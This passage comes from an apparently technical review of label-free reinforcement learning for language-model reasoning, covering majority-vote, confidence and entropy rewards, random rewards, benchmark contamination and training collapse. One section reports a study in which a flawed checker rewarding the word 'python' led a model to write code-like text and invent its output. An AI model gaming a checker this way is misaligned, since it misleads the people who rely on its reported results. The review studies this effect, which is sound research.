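| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 | 15.8 | 32.7 | 73.0 |
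| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 23.3 | 60.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 24.0 | 55.8 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 | 10.0 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 | 69.2 | 89.6 | 90.9 |

Because TTRL trains on the test questions, these scores measure how well the model adapts to those questions. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 using the correct answers, and TTRL's accuracy curve came close to the curve from that training. When they trained the model with TTRL on one benchmark and tested it on the others, its scores rose there too.

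Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set and tested it on separate problems with greedy decoding. On MATH-500, its score rose from 54.4 to 61.2 percent with self-certainty as the reward, and to 63.6 percent with either a verified or a majority reward. The 2.4-point difference is 12 problems out of 500, about what chance could produce. On GSM8K, self-certainty raised the score from 67.3 to 79.2 percent, while the verified reward raised it to 82.6 percent. In mathematics, rewarding confidence therefore produced scores close to those from rewarding known answers, with a small shortfall on GSM8K, the larger test.

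Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT, which rewards low token entropy, on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 76.2 to 82.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 49.6 to 54.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AIME 2024, it rose from 11.0 to 27.0 percent for the Qwen model but only from 6.1 to 8.2 percent for the Llama model. For every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions.

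Agarwal and colleagues compared EM-RL, which minimises entropy without using labels, with GRPO and a related algorithm, RLOO, both trained on 60,000 labelled examples. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, EM-RL performed about as well as the other two on most mathematics and coding tasks, and better on AMC, LeetCode and the mathematics benchmark Minerva. The gains in mathematics were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this model may be less capable at these problems to begin with, which would fit the requirement that a model already assigns useful probability to good solutions.

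Within one benchmark, gains also shrink as problems get harder. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest.

### Amplification and correction

He et al. tested whether this kind of training corrects wrong answers or only strengthens existing answers. They chose 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 100 epochs. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, with eight responses per step. After each epoch, they checked whether greedy decoding gave the correct answer.

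Greedy correctness flipped on only three of the 25 problems, two from wrong to correct and one from correct to wrong. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already gave, right or wrong. Because the sample is small, three flips are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

The three flips don't necessarily contradict the idea of amplification. On the two problems that became correct, the response with the highest reward was usually correct throughout training, even while greedy decoding still gave a wrong answer. The model already favoured the right solution by the measure used in training. On the problem that became wrong, the highest-reward response alternated between correct and incorrect.

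Amplification can raise scores substantially without correcting any wrong greedy answers. If greedy decoding is right on a problem but only 40 percent of sampled responses are, training can raise that share to nearly 100 percent while the greedy answer stays the same. Across the 25 problems, there was a net gain of one correct greedy answer, or 4 percentage points, but the average accuracy of sampled responses could have risen by much more.

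Zuo and colleagues' AIME result looks largely like amplification of answers the model already favored. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority answers were right on 37 percent of the problems, while its main score, which averages 16 sampled responses per question, was 12.9 percent. If the model had learned to give those same majority answers every time, its score would have risen to about 37 percent, close to the 40.2 percent it reached. Some answers to individual problems may still have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

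Amplifying the first votes explains less of the gain on AMC. He et al. report that a vote of 1,024 responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8 percent of problems, while the trained model was right 68.1 percent of the time with one response. (Their table labels the benchmark AIME 2024, but the trained scores for both of its models are identical to Zuo et al.'s AMC scores.) Training must therefore have changed the leading answer on some of these problems. Zuo et al. attribute this to a loop in which a better policy produces better votes, which improve the policy further.

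Such a loop is possible because the problems share the model's parameters, so training on one problem can change the most common answer to another. This sometimes helps even when the first problem's pseudo-label is wrong. The 25 separate runs exclude this effect by design. But a base model might also do badly in a vote because many of its responses never reach a readable answer. In that case, the comparison understates how much mathematics the model could already do.

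### Learned format and weak baselines

An automatic checker marks a response wrong if it can't find the final answer, so a model can score higher just by finishing its responses and putting the answer where the checker can find it. Zuo and colleagues' results suggest that this matters for base models. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9 percent on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3 percent on the hardest, but a model limited mainly by mathematical ability would do much better on the easy ones.

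The response lengths also suggest that much of the improvement on easy problems probably came from stopping after the answer. The untrained model wrote an average of 2,339 tokens on the easiest problems and 1,751 on the hardest, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it wrote 624 on the easiest and 985 on the hardest, so harder problems now got longer responses.

Weak baselines also complicate claims about model size. Zuo and colleagues conclude that TTRL scales naturally, because the average gain over four benchmarks was 14.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.7 for Qwen2.5-32B. But the 32B model started lower on MATH-500, at 55.8 percent against 60.5 for the 7B model, which is unlikely to reflect their relative ability. After training, the 32B model averaged 51.1 percent over the four benchmarks and the 7B model averaged 48.5, a difference of only 2.6 points.

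In Zhao and colleagues' smaller experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B started even lower, scoring 0.2 percent on GSM8K because it produced repetitive text in the chat format used for the test. Training with self-certainty raised this to 71.1 percent. The model could not have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence, so nearly all of the gain must have come from making its existing abilities usable.

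In Prabhudesai and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 83.4 percent on MATH-500 before any intrinsic reward, the same score that the base version of the model reached with TTRL. The two groups used different test setups, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that TTRL, without labels, recovered roughly what ordinary post-training provides. On AIME 2024, the instruction-tuned model scored only 14.3 percent, well below the 40.2 percent that the base model reached with TTRL, so a weak baseline is a poor explanation for that result.

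Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the format explanation directly by training the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. RENT scored higher in 25 of 30 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they also ran majority, self-certainty and random rewards, where a coin toss gave each response 0 or 1. The scores, in percent, were:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
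|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Majority | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Negative entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

The format reward's average gain was about a third of RENT's and nearly half that of each of the other two intrinsic rewards. The random reward matched the format reward to within half a point on every benchmark, so the model may have learned little from it beyond format. Rewarding agreement or confidence added another 3 to 5 points on average. RENT's overall lead over the majority reward comes from AIME, where the difference is about three problems. Each reward scores higher on two of the other four benchmarks, and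 their averages over those four differ by about 0.1 points. Prabhudesai and colleagues report standard deviations over repeated sampling, which don't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

The best evidence against the format explanation comes from DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B. It had already received extensive reasoning training and scored 51.7 percent on AIME 2024, so it could clearly finish a response and present an answer. TTRL still raised its score to 69.2 percent, a gain of about five problems.

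### Contamination and random rewards

Random rewards have a much larger effect on some Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate that followed a 2025 paper on spurious rewards by Shao and colleagues, in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. A large MATH-500 gain by a Qwen mathematics model is therefore weak evidence that a reward carries information about correctness.

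On average, a random reward shouldn't teach a model anything. Because the reward is independent of the response, every response has an expected advantage of zero, and the random pushes on token probabilities cancel over many updates. One proposed explanation for its effect is that GRPO's clipping rule prevents them from cancelling completely. With a clipping band of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72 but can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping therefore removes some of the downward pushes but none of the upward ones, so likely tokens become more likely. Shao and colleagues argued that in Qwen models this strengthens a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

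Another explanation is contamination, which means that the benchmark's problems were in the model's pretraining data and the model may remember the answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which models saw the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed only 3.8 percent. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

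Contamination and sharpening can occur together. If a model has partly memorized a test answer, that answer may be both its most common one and the correct one, so a majority reward would strengthen it and accuracy would rise. The gain would be real on that test but would be weak evidence of improvement on new problems, where the model has no memorized answer.

The remaining explanation in the review is that stronger models generally benefit from random rewards. Its supporters calculate that the clipping bias is too small to act as a training signal, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), researchers also disagree about whether random rewards consistently improve reasoning, since some experiments found that they made it worse. These studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and *Checking the Checkers*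 describes the question as open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that random rewards bring out abilities a model already has. In its experiments, OLMo-2 trained on sequences of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy after 500 training steps differed sharply between the two conditions, although neither the rewards nor the random tokens contained anything to learn from. The starting model also mattered, since one version of OLMo-2 changed more than another when both trained on identical responses with identical random rewards.

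Even the direction of the entropy change may not matter much on these benchmarks. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* follows up an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by about 25 percent on MATH-500 when training only encouraged higher entropy, with no reward for answers. If raising and lowering entropy both help the same kind of model, some of the improvement probably doesn't come from confidence being a guide to correctness. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that training only to maximise entropy eventually collapses, whereas their own entropy-minimisation runs converged.

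Other results are harder to attribute to Qwen's peculiarities or to contamination. TTRL raised the MATH-500 scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 15 points and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct by 10, although those models may also have seen some of the benchmark. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* addresses contamination more directly with a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. About ten gradient steps on a single unlabelled problem still improved the model's mathematics, logic and coding. The decontaminated data make memorised answers an unlikely cause, and such a short run on one problem can hardly have taught the model new mathematics, so the result supports the explanation that training sharpens existing abilities.

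### Code and open-ended tasks

Confidence rewards can be used on programming tasks that don't allow a vote, but they still need confident programs to be correct more often than hesitant ones. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on LiveCodeBench, which asks for working programs, and on CRUXEval-O, which asks what a given program will output. The scores, in percent, were:

| Reward | Training problems | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
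|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Verified | Mathematics | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority | Mathematics | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | Mathematics | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Self-certainty | Programming | 15.3 | 41.1 |

Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that self-certainty generalises better than a reward for correct answers, because it scores the whole response. But in the last two rows, a model trained on 3,200 programming problems did no better at code than one trained only on mathematics, so self-certainty probably just improved something general, such as clear and well-structured writing. The programming run was shorter and used a lower learning rate, which may have hidden an advantage of training on code. It also raised the model's GSM8K score from 67.3 to 74.3 percent, which again suggests a general effect.

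Agarwal and colleagues found stronger results on code. EM-FT, which directly lowers token entropy on the model's own outputs, outperformed both algorithms that use labels on LeetCode. They also lowered entropy without training, by adjusting the next-token distributions as the model generated text. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or exceeded GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. Since the weights stayed the same, the model must already have been able to write those programs.

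Lowering a model's entropy doesn't help when its confidence is only weakly related to the quality of its answers. Agarwal and colleagues tried entropy minimisation on a task that requires reasoning about an individual person's values. Qwen2.5 did poorly without fine-tuning on labelled examples, and entropy minimisation didn't improve its results. A less extreme case is GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29.1 percent before TTRL, only slightly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, and 27.7 percent afterwards.

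## When do wrong majority answers cancel out, and when do they entrench a bias?

Training with a majority reward can lift a model's accuracy above that of a large initial vote. TTRL took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 83.4 percent on MATH-500 with single responses, while a vote of 64 responses from the untrained model was right only 66.4 percent of the time. The reward must therefore do more than make each problem's leading answer more common. Training on wrong pseudo-labels can also make a model better at other problems, so wrong majority answers can help as well as harm.

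When the majority answer is wrong, most responses can still get the right reward, because wrong answers rarely match a wrong majority. *Checking the Checkers* cites figures from the start of a TTRL run in which only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct but 92 percent of the rewards were. For example, if none of 64 responses is correct and 5 of them share the winning answer, the other 59 correctly get a reward of 0, so 92 percent of the rewards are right. But training makes only those 5 wrong responses more likely, so mostly accurate rewards can still push the model toward a wrong answer.

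### Training on wrong answers

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 epochs each. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, and on all six problems the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Even so, on two problems that the model had not trained on, its greedy-decoded answers went from wrong at the start of training to right by the end.

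The two test problems were the ones that had become correct in the 25-problem experiment, so the model already favoured the right solutions and only needed to become more confident in them. The result shows that sharpening on one problem can carry over to another, but not how often this helps, because the test problems were not chosen at random.

A second test used 32 problems from DAPO-17k on which a wrong answer had won a vote among 64 responses with more than 40 percent of the votes. Training used votes among eight responses, so one or two pseudo-labels were correct at a few early steps, but none were correct after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

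Errors can't have cancelled across problems in the first test, because each run had only one problem. In the second, nearly every label was wrong, and every step used the same 32 problems. More likely, rewarding a response with a wrong answer can still strengthen habits that are useful on every problem, such as organising the response well, finishing within the length limit and presenting the answer where the checker can find it. Neither test separates the effect of these habits from better mathematics.

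### Adding the updates from many problems

Wilson and colleagues offer a broader explanation, which depends on training with many problems at once. GRPO calculates an update for each problem, adds these together, and applies the total to one set of weights. If $g_i(r)$ is the update that reward $r$ produces from problem $i$, a step with $B$ problems moves the weights in the direction

$$G(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i(r)$$

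The majority reward and the verified reward give identical updates on problems where the majority answer is correct, so their total updates differ only because of problems where it is wrong. Whether that difference matters depends on whether the errors from those problems cancel out or push the model in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues split the majority update into a part along the verified update and a part at right angles to it:

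$$G_{\text{maj}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{ver}}+E_\perp,\qquad R_\perp=\frac{\|E_\perp\|}{\|G_{\text{ver}}\|}$$

Here β is the shrinkage (unrelated to the KL weight in earlier formulas), and $R_\perp$ measures the misdirection. If the verified update points north, shrinkage shortens the northward part of the step, while misdirection adds a step to the east or west. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so only misdirection changes what the model learns.

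The size of a sum of vectors depends on how far they point the same way. For $B$ vectors with root-mean-square length $s$ and average alignment $\bar\rho$, where alignment is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical vectors,

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2=B\,s^2\big(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\big)$$

The length of the sum grows as the square root of $B$ if the vectors have no alignment, and in proportion to $B$ if they have any positive alignment and $B$ is well above $1/\bar\rho$. A hundred vectors of length 1 add up to a length of 10 with no alignment and about 17 with an alignment of 0.02. For ten thousand vectors, the length is 100 with no alignment and about 1,420 with an alignment of 0.02.

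Applying this to the errors and the verified updates gives the misdirection for a batch in which a fraction ε of the problems have wrong majorities:

$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

The subscript $e$ refers to the errors and $g$ to the verified updates. Suppose 30 percent of the majority answers are wrong, errors and verified updates are equally large, and the verified updates have an alignment of 0.02. If the errors are unrelated to one another, misdirection is 0.22 with 256 problems and 0.08 with 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the verified updates, the same increase in batch size lowers misdirection only from 0.35 to about 0.31, and no batch size brings it below 0.30.

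On this account, a model can be consistently wrong within one problem or across problems. If it gives the same wrong answer to one problem every time, more votes will never expose the error. The resulting update can still cancel out against those from other problems, because cancellation requires only that the updates be unrelated to each other.

### Comparing the updates of five models

To test the theory, Wilson and colleagues calculated the gradient of each response's log-probability and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. This let them reweight the same responses by any reward and compare the resulting updates. They did this for three Qwen base models and two instruction-tuned Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

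The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Even two verified updates have a cosine well below 1 if they come from different problems, because much of each update is specific to its problems. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems into halves and corrected for this noise:

$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

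where $X$ is the cosine between the majority update from one half and the verified update from the other, $Y$ is the cosine between the two verified updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between the two majority updates. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the values are 0.360, 0.371 and 0.352. The raw agreement looks poor, but the verified update agrees with itself hardly any better, so the corrected cosine is about 1.

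The corrected cosines for all five models were between 1.00 and 1.01. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.) Some estimates are more precise than others. The confidence interval for Qwen3-1.7B-Base starts at 0.988, which allows an angle of up to about 9 degrees between the expected updates. The interval for the smaller Llama model starts at 0.921, which allows up to about 23 degrees.

The errors also fit the theory. In Qwen3-4B-Base, verified updates had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems with correct majorities and 0.007 on the others. The errors of the majority reward had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as a random reward. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the verified update becomes larger than the problem-specific part at about 40 to 65 problems, depending on the model, and their training used 256.

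Updates from other problems can then outweigh the effect of a wrong label. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the analysed problems had a wrong majority answer. Based on gradient estimates, the combined update from the majority labels still raised the expected verified reward on 82 percent of these problems.

Wilson and colleagues report that, at practical batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. This probably understates each problem's importance, because their measure grows with the square of the movement. A step ten times smaller produced about a hundredth of the change. Taking square roots puts the share at roughly 3 to 9 percent of the movement itself.

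More importantly, the comparison includes only problems with both correct and incorrect responses, because the verified update is otherwise zero. This removed 92 of the 256 problems in the main batch, many of which still produce an update under the majority reward. When Wilson and colleagues put them back, the corrected cosine remained close to 1, at 0.985, but the majority update went from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the verified update, and misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Hard problems therefore add much movement that verified training would not make, and this movement cancels only if it stays unrelated across problems and steps.

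Some of the agreement may also come from the model learning to format its answers. At the start, a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses had no answer the program could read. Both rewards give such responses 0, so both favour readable answers on every problem. Formatting can't explain all of the agreement, because the instruction-tuned Llama models show it too, but Wilson and colleagues did not measure how much formatting contributed.

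### The same error rate with different errors

The clearest support for the theory comes from deliberately corrupting the verified reward. If each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of everything else, a correct response has an expected reward of $1-\varepsilon$ and an incorrect one has $\varepsilon$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$. GRPO compares responses within a group, so when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the expected update points in the same direction but is 60 percent as long.

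Wilson and colleagues compared this with flips that followed a rule. They marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, so that the errors favoured short responses on every problem. Both versions used the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips tied to length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
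| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

At a 30 percent error rate, the length rule turned the update slightly away from the verified direction, while random flips had no detectable effect on direction. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a reward will mislead the model.

These measurements capture a single moment, but complete training runs show a similar contrast. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on decimal addition and subtraction with an altered checker. Moderate random errors in the checker mostly delayed learning. But when the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed. The model learned to write Python-like code and then invent its output. *Checking the Checkers* reports a final accuracy of 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under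 an accurate checker.

The checker's error rate was low when that collapse began. Few early responses contained the word, but those that did earned a reward whatever the problem, so training made them more common and the error rate rose. The rate of random flips stays constant because a policy can't learn to cause them. When Egashira and colleagues used "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy stopped improving early but did not collapse, because the model could add the word and still do the arithmetic correctly.

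Some models also tolerate random errors better than others. *Checking the Checkers* reviews experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40 percent of problems, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

Wrong majorities resemble a model's own mistakes more than they resemble random flips, and those mistakes do more damage. The same review describes how Zhu and Kang trained with wrong reference answers taken from a model's own errors. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10 percent of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Egashira and colleagues describe this as a reduced gain rather than a collapse, which fits the 32-problem test, but it also means that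 errors specific to each problem still limit how much the model gains from training.

Zhu and Kang's labels were fixed in advance, whereas a majority reward takes a new vote at each step. To test the effect of old labels, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses at step 20 of their majority run with the original model's majority answers. The old labels were nearly as accurate as the current ones (33 against 35 percent), but the resulting update delivered only 63 percent of the verified component, compared with 98 percent for current votes.

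### Preferences that apply to every problem

A majority reward differs from a verified one only where the majority is wrong. A reward for confidence scores every response to every problem, so any tendency to prefer one style of response enters the whole batch. Wilson and colleagues compared several rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Rewards that differ from the verified reward | Corrected cosine |
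|---|---|---|
| Majority | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor), adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |
| Answer of a randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | – | 0.902 |
| Response length | – | −0.415 |

The learned reward model is a separate network trained to score responses, and its preferences also apply to every problem. The confidence intervals for this model, both votes and the adjusted Intuitor reward all lie below 1, but the departures from 1 are small, equivalent to angles of about 11 to 16 degrees. The majority reward's interval includes 1.

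Choosing a response at random and rewarding its answer favors the most frequent answers, because they are chosen most often. On average, each response's reward equals the fraction of the group that gives the same answer, which is EMPO's reward. The result therefore suggests that EMPO's reward would also depart slightly from the verified direction, although Wilson and colleagues did not test it.

Length is the only shared preference in self-certainty that Wilson and colleagues measured directly. For Qwen2.5-7B, Intuitor's corrected cosine was only 0.536, and adjusting for response length raised it to 0.959. Most of the departure in that model therefore came from favouring responses of a particular length. The Llama models behaved differently. For the 8-billion-parameter model, adjusting for length lowered the cosine from 0.883 to 0.756, an angle of about 41 degrees, so something other than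 length must be involved. It could be a preference for familiar phrasing or predictable formatting, but the researchers did not identify it.

How far a reward misleads depends on the size and direction of its errors as well as on how closely they align with each other. The learned reward model's errors were more closely aligned than those from flipping 20 percent of rewards by length, yet its corrected cosine was 0.982, compared with 0.287 for the length-based flips. A shared error that lies along the verified direction causes only shrinkage, so a shared preference is harmful to the extent that it is large and unrelated to correctness.

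### How a small shared preference spreads

Wilson and colleagues explain when an existing preference survives averaging, but a majority reward can also enlarge a preference that starts out tiny. Ding shows how, using $N$ problems with two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds of A on problem $i$, written $z_i$, depend partly on the problem's own parameter and partly on a parameter that moves every problem the same way. On average they change at the rate

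$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where η is the step size, $F$ is the average update from a problem's own votes, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. With three samples, $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of A.

Suppose the probability of A is 0.6 on 60 of 100 problems and 0.4 on the other 40. $F$ is 0.048 on the first group and −0.048 on the second, so its average is 0.0096. If λ is 0.3, the shared parameter pushes every problem toward A at a rate of 0.00086η. The votes on a problem where B is more likely push it back toward B at only 0.00048η. The problem therefore moves toward A, although most of its votes are for B.

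An even split can still develop into a shared preference. If half the problems start at $p = 0.6$ and half at $p = 0.4$, their pushes cancel. But if sampling noise moves them all slightly toward A, to 0.62 and 0.42, $F$ becomes 0.057 and −0.039, so the average push is toward A and the shared preference grows. If the problems had started at 0.9 and 0.1, a similar shift would have produced an average push back toward B. In Ding's model, problems amplify a shared preference when $p$ is between about 0.21 and 0.79 and suppress it when $p$ is outside that range.

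Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, with a majority reward. Removing the shared direction from its output layer prevented the collapse toward a common answer, and restoring the direction made the collapse return. The test isolates the cause well, but the network is far simpler than a language model solving mathematics problems.

Hwang and colleagues found a related effect in real language models in their MMLU-Pro runs, where every question had the same ten answer letters. Questions that settled early kept pushing the rest toward the answer letters that had won. A simulation run before training predicted how the frequency of each letter would shift, and its predictions correlated with the results at 0.97.

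Mathematics problems rarely share a final answer, which may be why Wilson and colleagues found almost no alignment between errors. Ding suggests that a preference for a certain format, short answers or a particular number could have the same effect as a shared answer. If such a preference starts small and grows, measurements from the first 20 steps could easily miss it.

The majority run shows a slight hint of such a build-up. Between steps 3 and 11, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for verified updates. The accumulated error grew a little faster than a random walk would. Nine steps are too few to tell whether this continues.

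### One problem or many

The calculation in which one answer ends up with all the probability assumes that the same problem returns at every step. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, trained for 26 steps with 256 problems each, or 6,656 in total. They drew these from a set of about 29,000, so they did not need to repeat a problem, and a wrong majority could not reinforce itself through repeated votes.

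An error that recurs in 80 updates accumulates to 80 times its size, while 80 unrelated errors of that size add up to only about 9 times. TTRL trains on the same 30 AIME problems for 80 episodes, so it is much closer to the single-problem case. This fits the severe narrowing that Zhou and colleagues measured after training on AIME.

Wrong majority answers can become correct during training when the problems are new. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in its training data. The initial majority vote of 64 responses was wrong on 66 problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those (20 percent), whereas resampling alone corrected 7 percent of wrong votes. Only 3 of the 68 correct majorities became wrong.

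The final results were still better with verified rewards. After 20 steps, maj@64 on all of MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with the majority reward and to 0.845 with the verified reward. Single-response accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with the majority reward and 26.2 with the verified reward. The majority reward therefore achieved about 90 percent of the verified reward's gain with one response, but about a quarter of it with a vote of 64. It made correct answers more frequent much more than it changed which answer was most frequent. The majority reward did not trail the verified reward on pass@64, which was measured earlier in training on the hardest problems.

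Similar updates at each step can therefore lead to different models. Doubling the batch to 512 problems left an estimated gap in maj@64 at step 10, although the confidence interval just included zero. Wilson and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. They trained only one model, with two runs per reward. They also report that its entropy rose sharply after step 15 under the majority reward, but did not analyse why. Their evidence that errors cancel is good for early training on varied mathematics problems, but much weaker for long runs.

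### Misconceptions and social bias

The theory predicts that wrong majority answers will cause more trouble in subjects where a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions. Wilson and colleagues give widely held misconceptions as an example, but they tested only mathematics. A model that has absorbed a popular false belief about medicine might answer many related questions wrongly. The updates from those answers could point in a common direction, and larger batches would then not remove the error.

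*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* divides the error in pseudo-labels into variation from drawing a limited number of responses and bias in the model's most frequent answer. Drawing more responses reduces the variation, but the bias generally cannot be identified without outside information.

Social bias could spread in the same way, though this is conjecture. A model might be given questions that mention a man and a woman without saying which is the nurse, and pick the woman 60 percent of the time. Rewarding the majority answer would tend to push the model toward the woman on each question, and because the questions share a stereotype, the updates would probably reinforce one another. The model could end up picking the woman almost every time, even on questions outside the training set, although the text never supports that answer.

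None of these experiments tests that prediction. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on such questions with majority rewards and another with rewards that are wrong equally often but at random, then compare their answers to new questions. If the stereotype grew much more in the first copy, shared errors would be the likely cause.

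## Why does accuracy fall when training continues?

The evidence that errors from wrong majorities cancel out covers only the first 26 steps of training. Runs of hundreds of steps usually end in training collapse, in which the intrinsic reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. Lock-in can't fully explain this, because if the model only settled on its initial majority answer to each problem, accuracy would level off at the share of problems where that answer was right. In training collapse, the model also starts to fail on problems where its majority answer used to be right.

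### A rising reward and falling accuracy

He and colleagues tracked this process in the runs mentioned earlier, which trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k with either a majority or a verified reward. Each step used 64 problems and eight responses per problem. They measured entropy and accuracy on three benchmarks, as well as the average majority reward and reward accuracy, the fraction of responses for which the majority reward equals the verified reward.

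In the early steps, majority votes worked about as well as known answers. After that, the majority reward kept rising, but reward accuracy and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell.

Reward accuracy would fall somewhat even if training only locked in each problem's initial majority answer. It starts high even on problems where the majority is wrong, because scattered wrong answers correctly earn 0, but it drops to zero once every response gives the majority answer. Problems with a correct majority end at 100 percent. If the majority is right on 40 of 100 problems, lock-in alone would leave average reward accuracy at 40 percent. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the majority reward, reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200. The majority answer had therefore become wrong on nearly every problem, including those where it was correct at first.

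He and colleagues also tested whether better settings could prevent the fall. For the majority reward, they varied four settings one at a time:

| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | Unstable at 0.6 and 0.8; lasted longer at 1.2 but reached a lower peak |
| Responses per problem | 4 to 32 | Collapse within 180 steps with 32 and within 220 with 16; none in one pass over the data with 4 or 8 |
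| Problems per weight update | 1 to 64 | Collapse within 20 steps with 1; most stable with 64 |
| KL penalty | None or 0.005 | Delayed collapse by about 40 steps |

Larger votes are more reliable, but they also favour the leading answer more consistently, which may be why extra responses brought the collapse forward.

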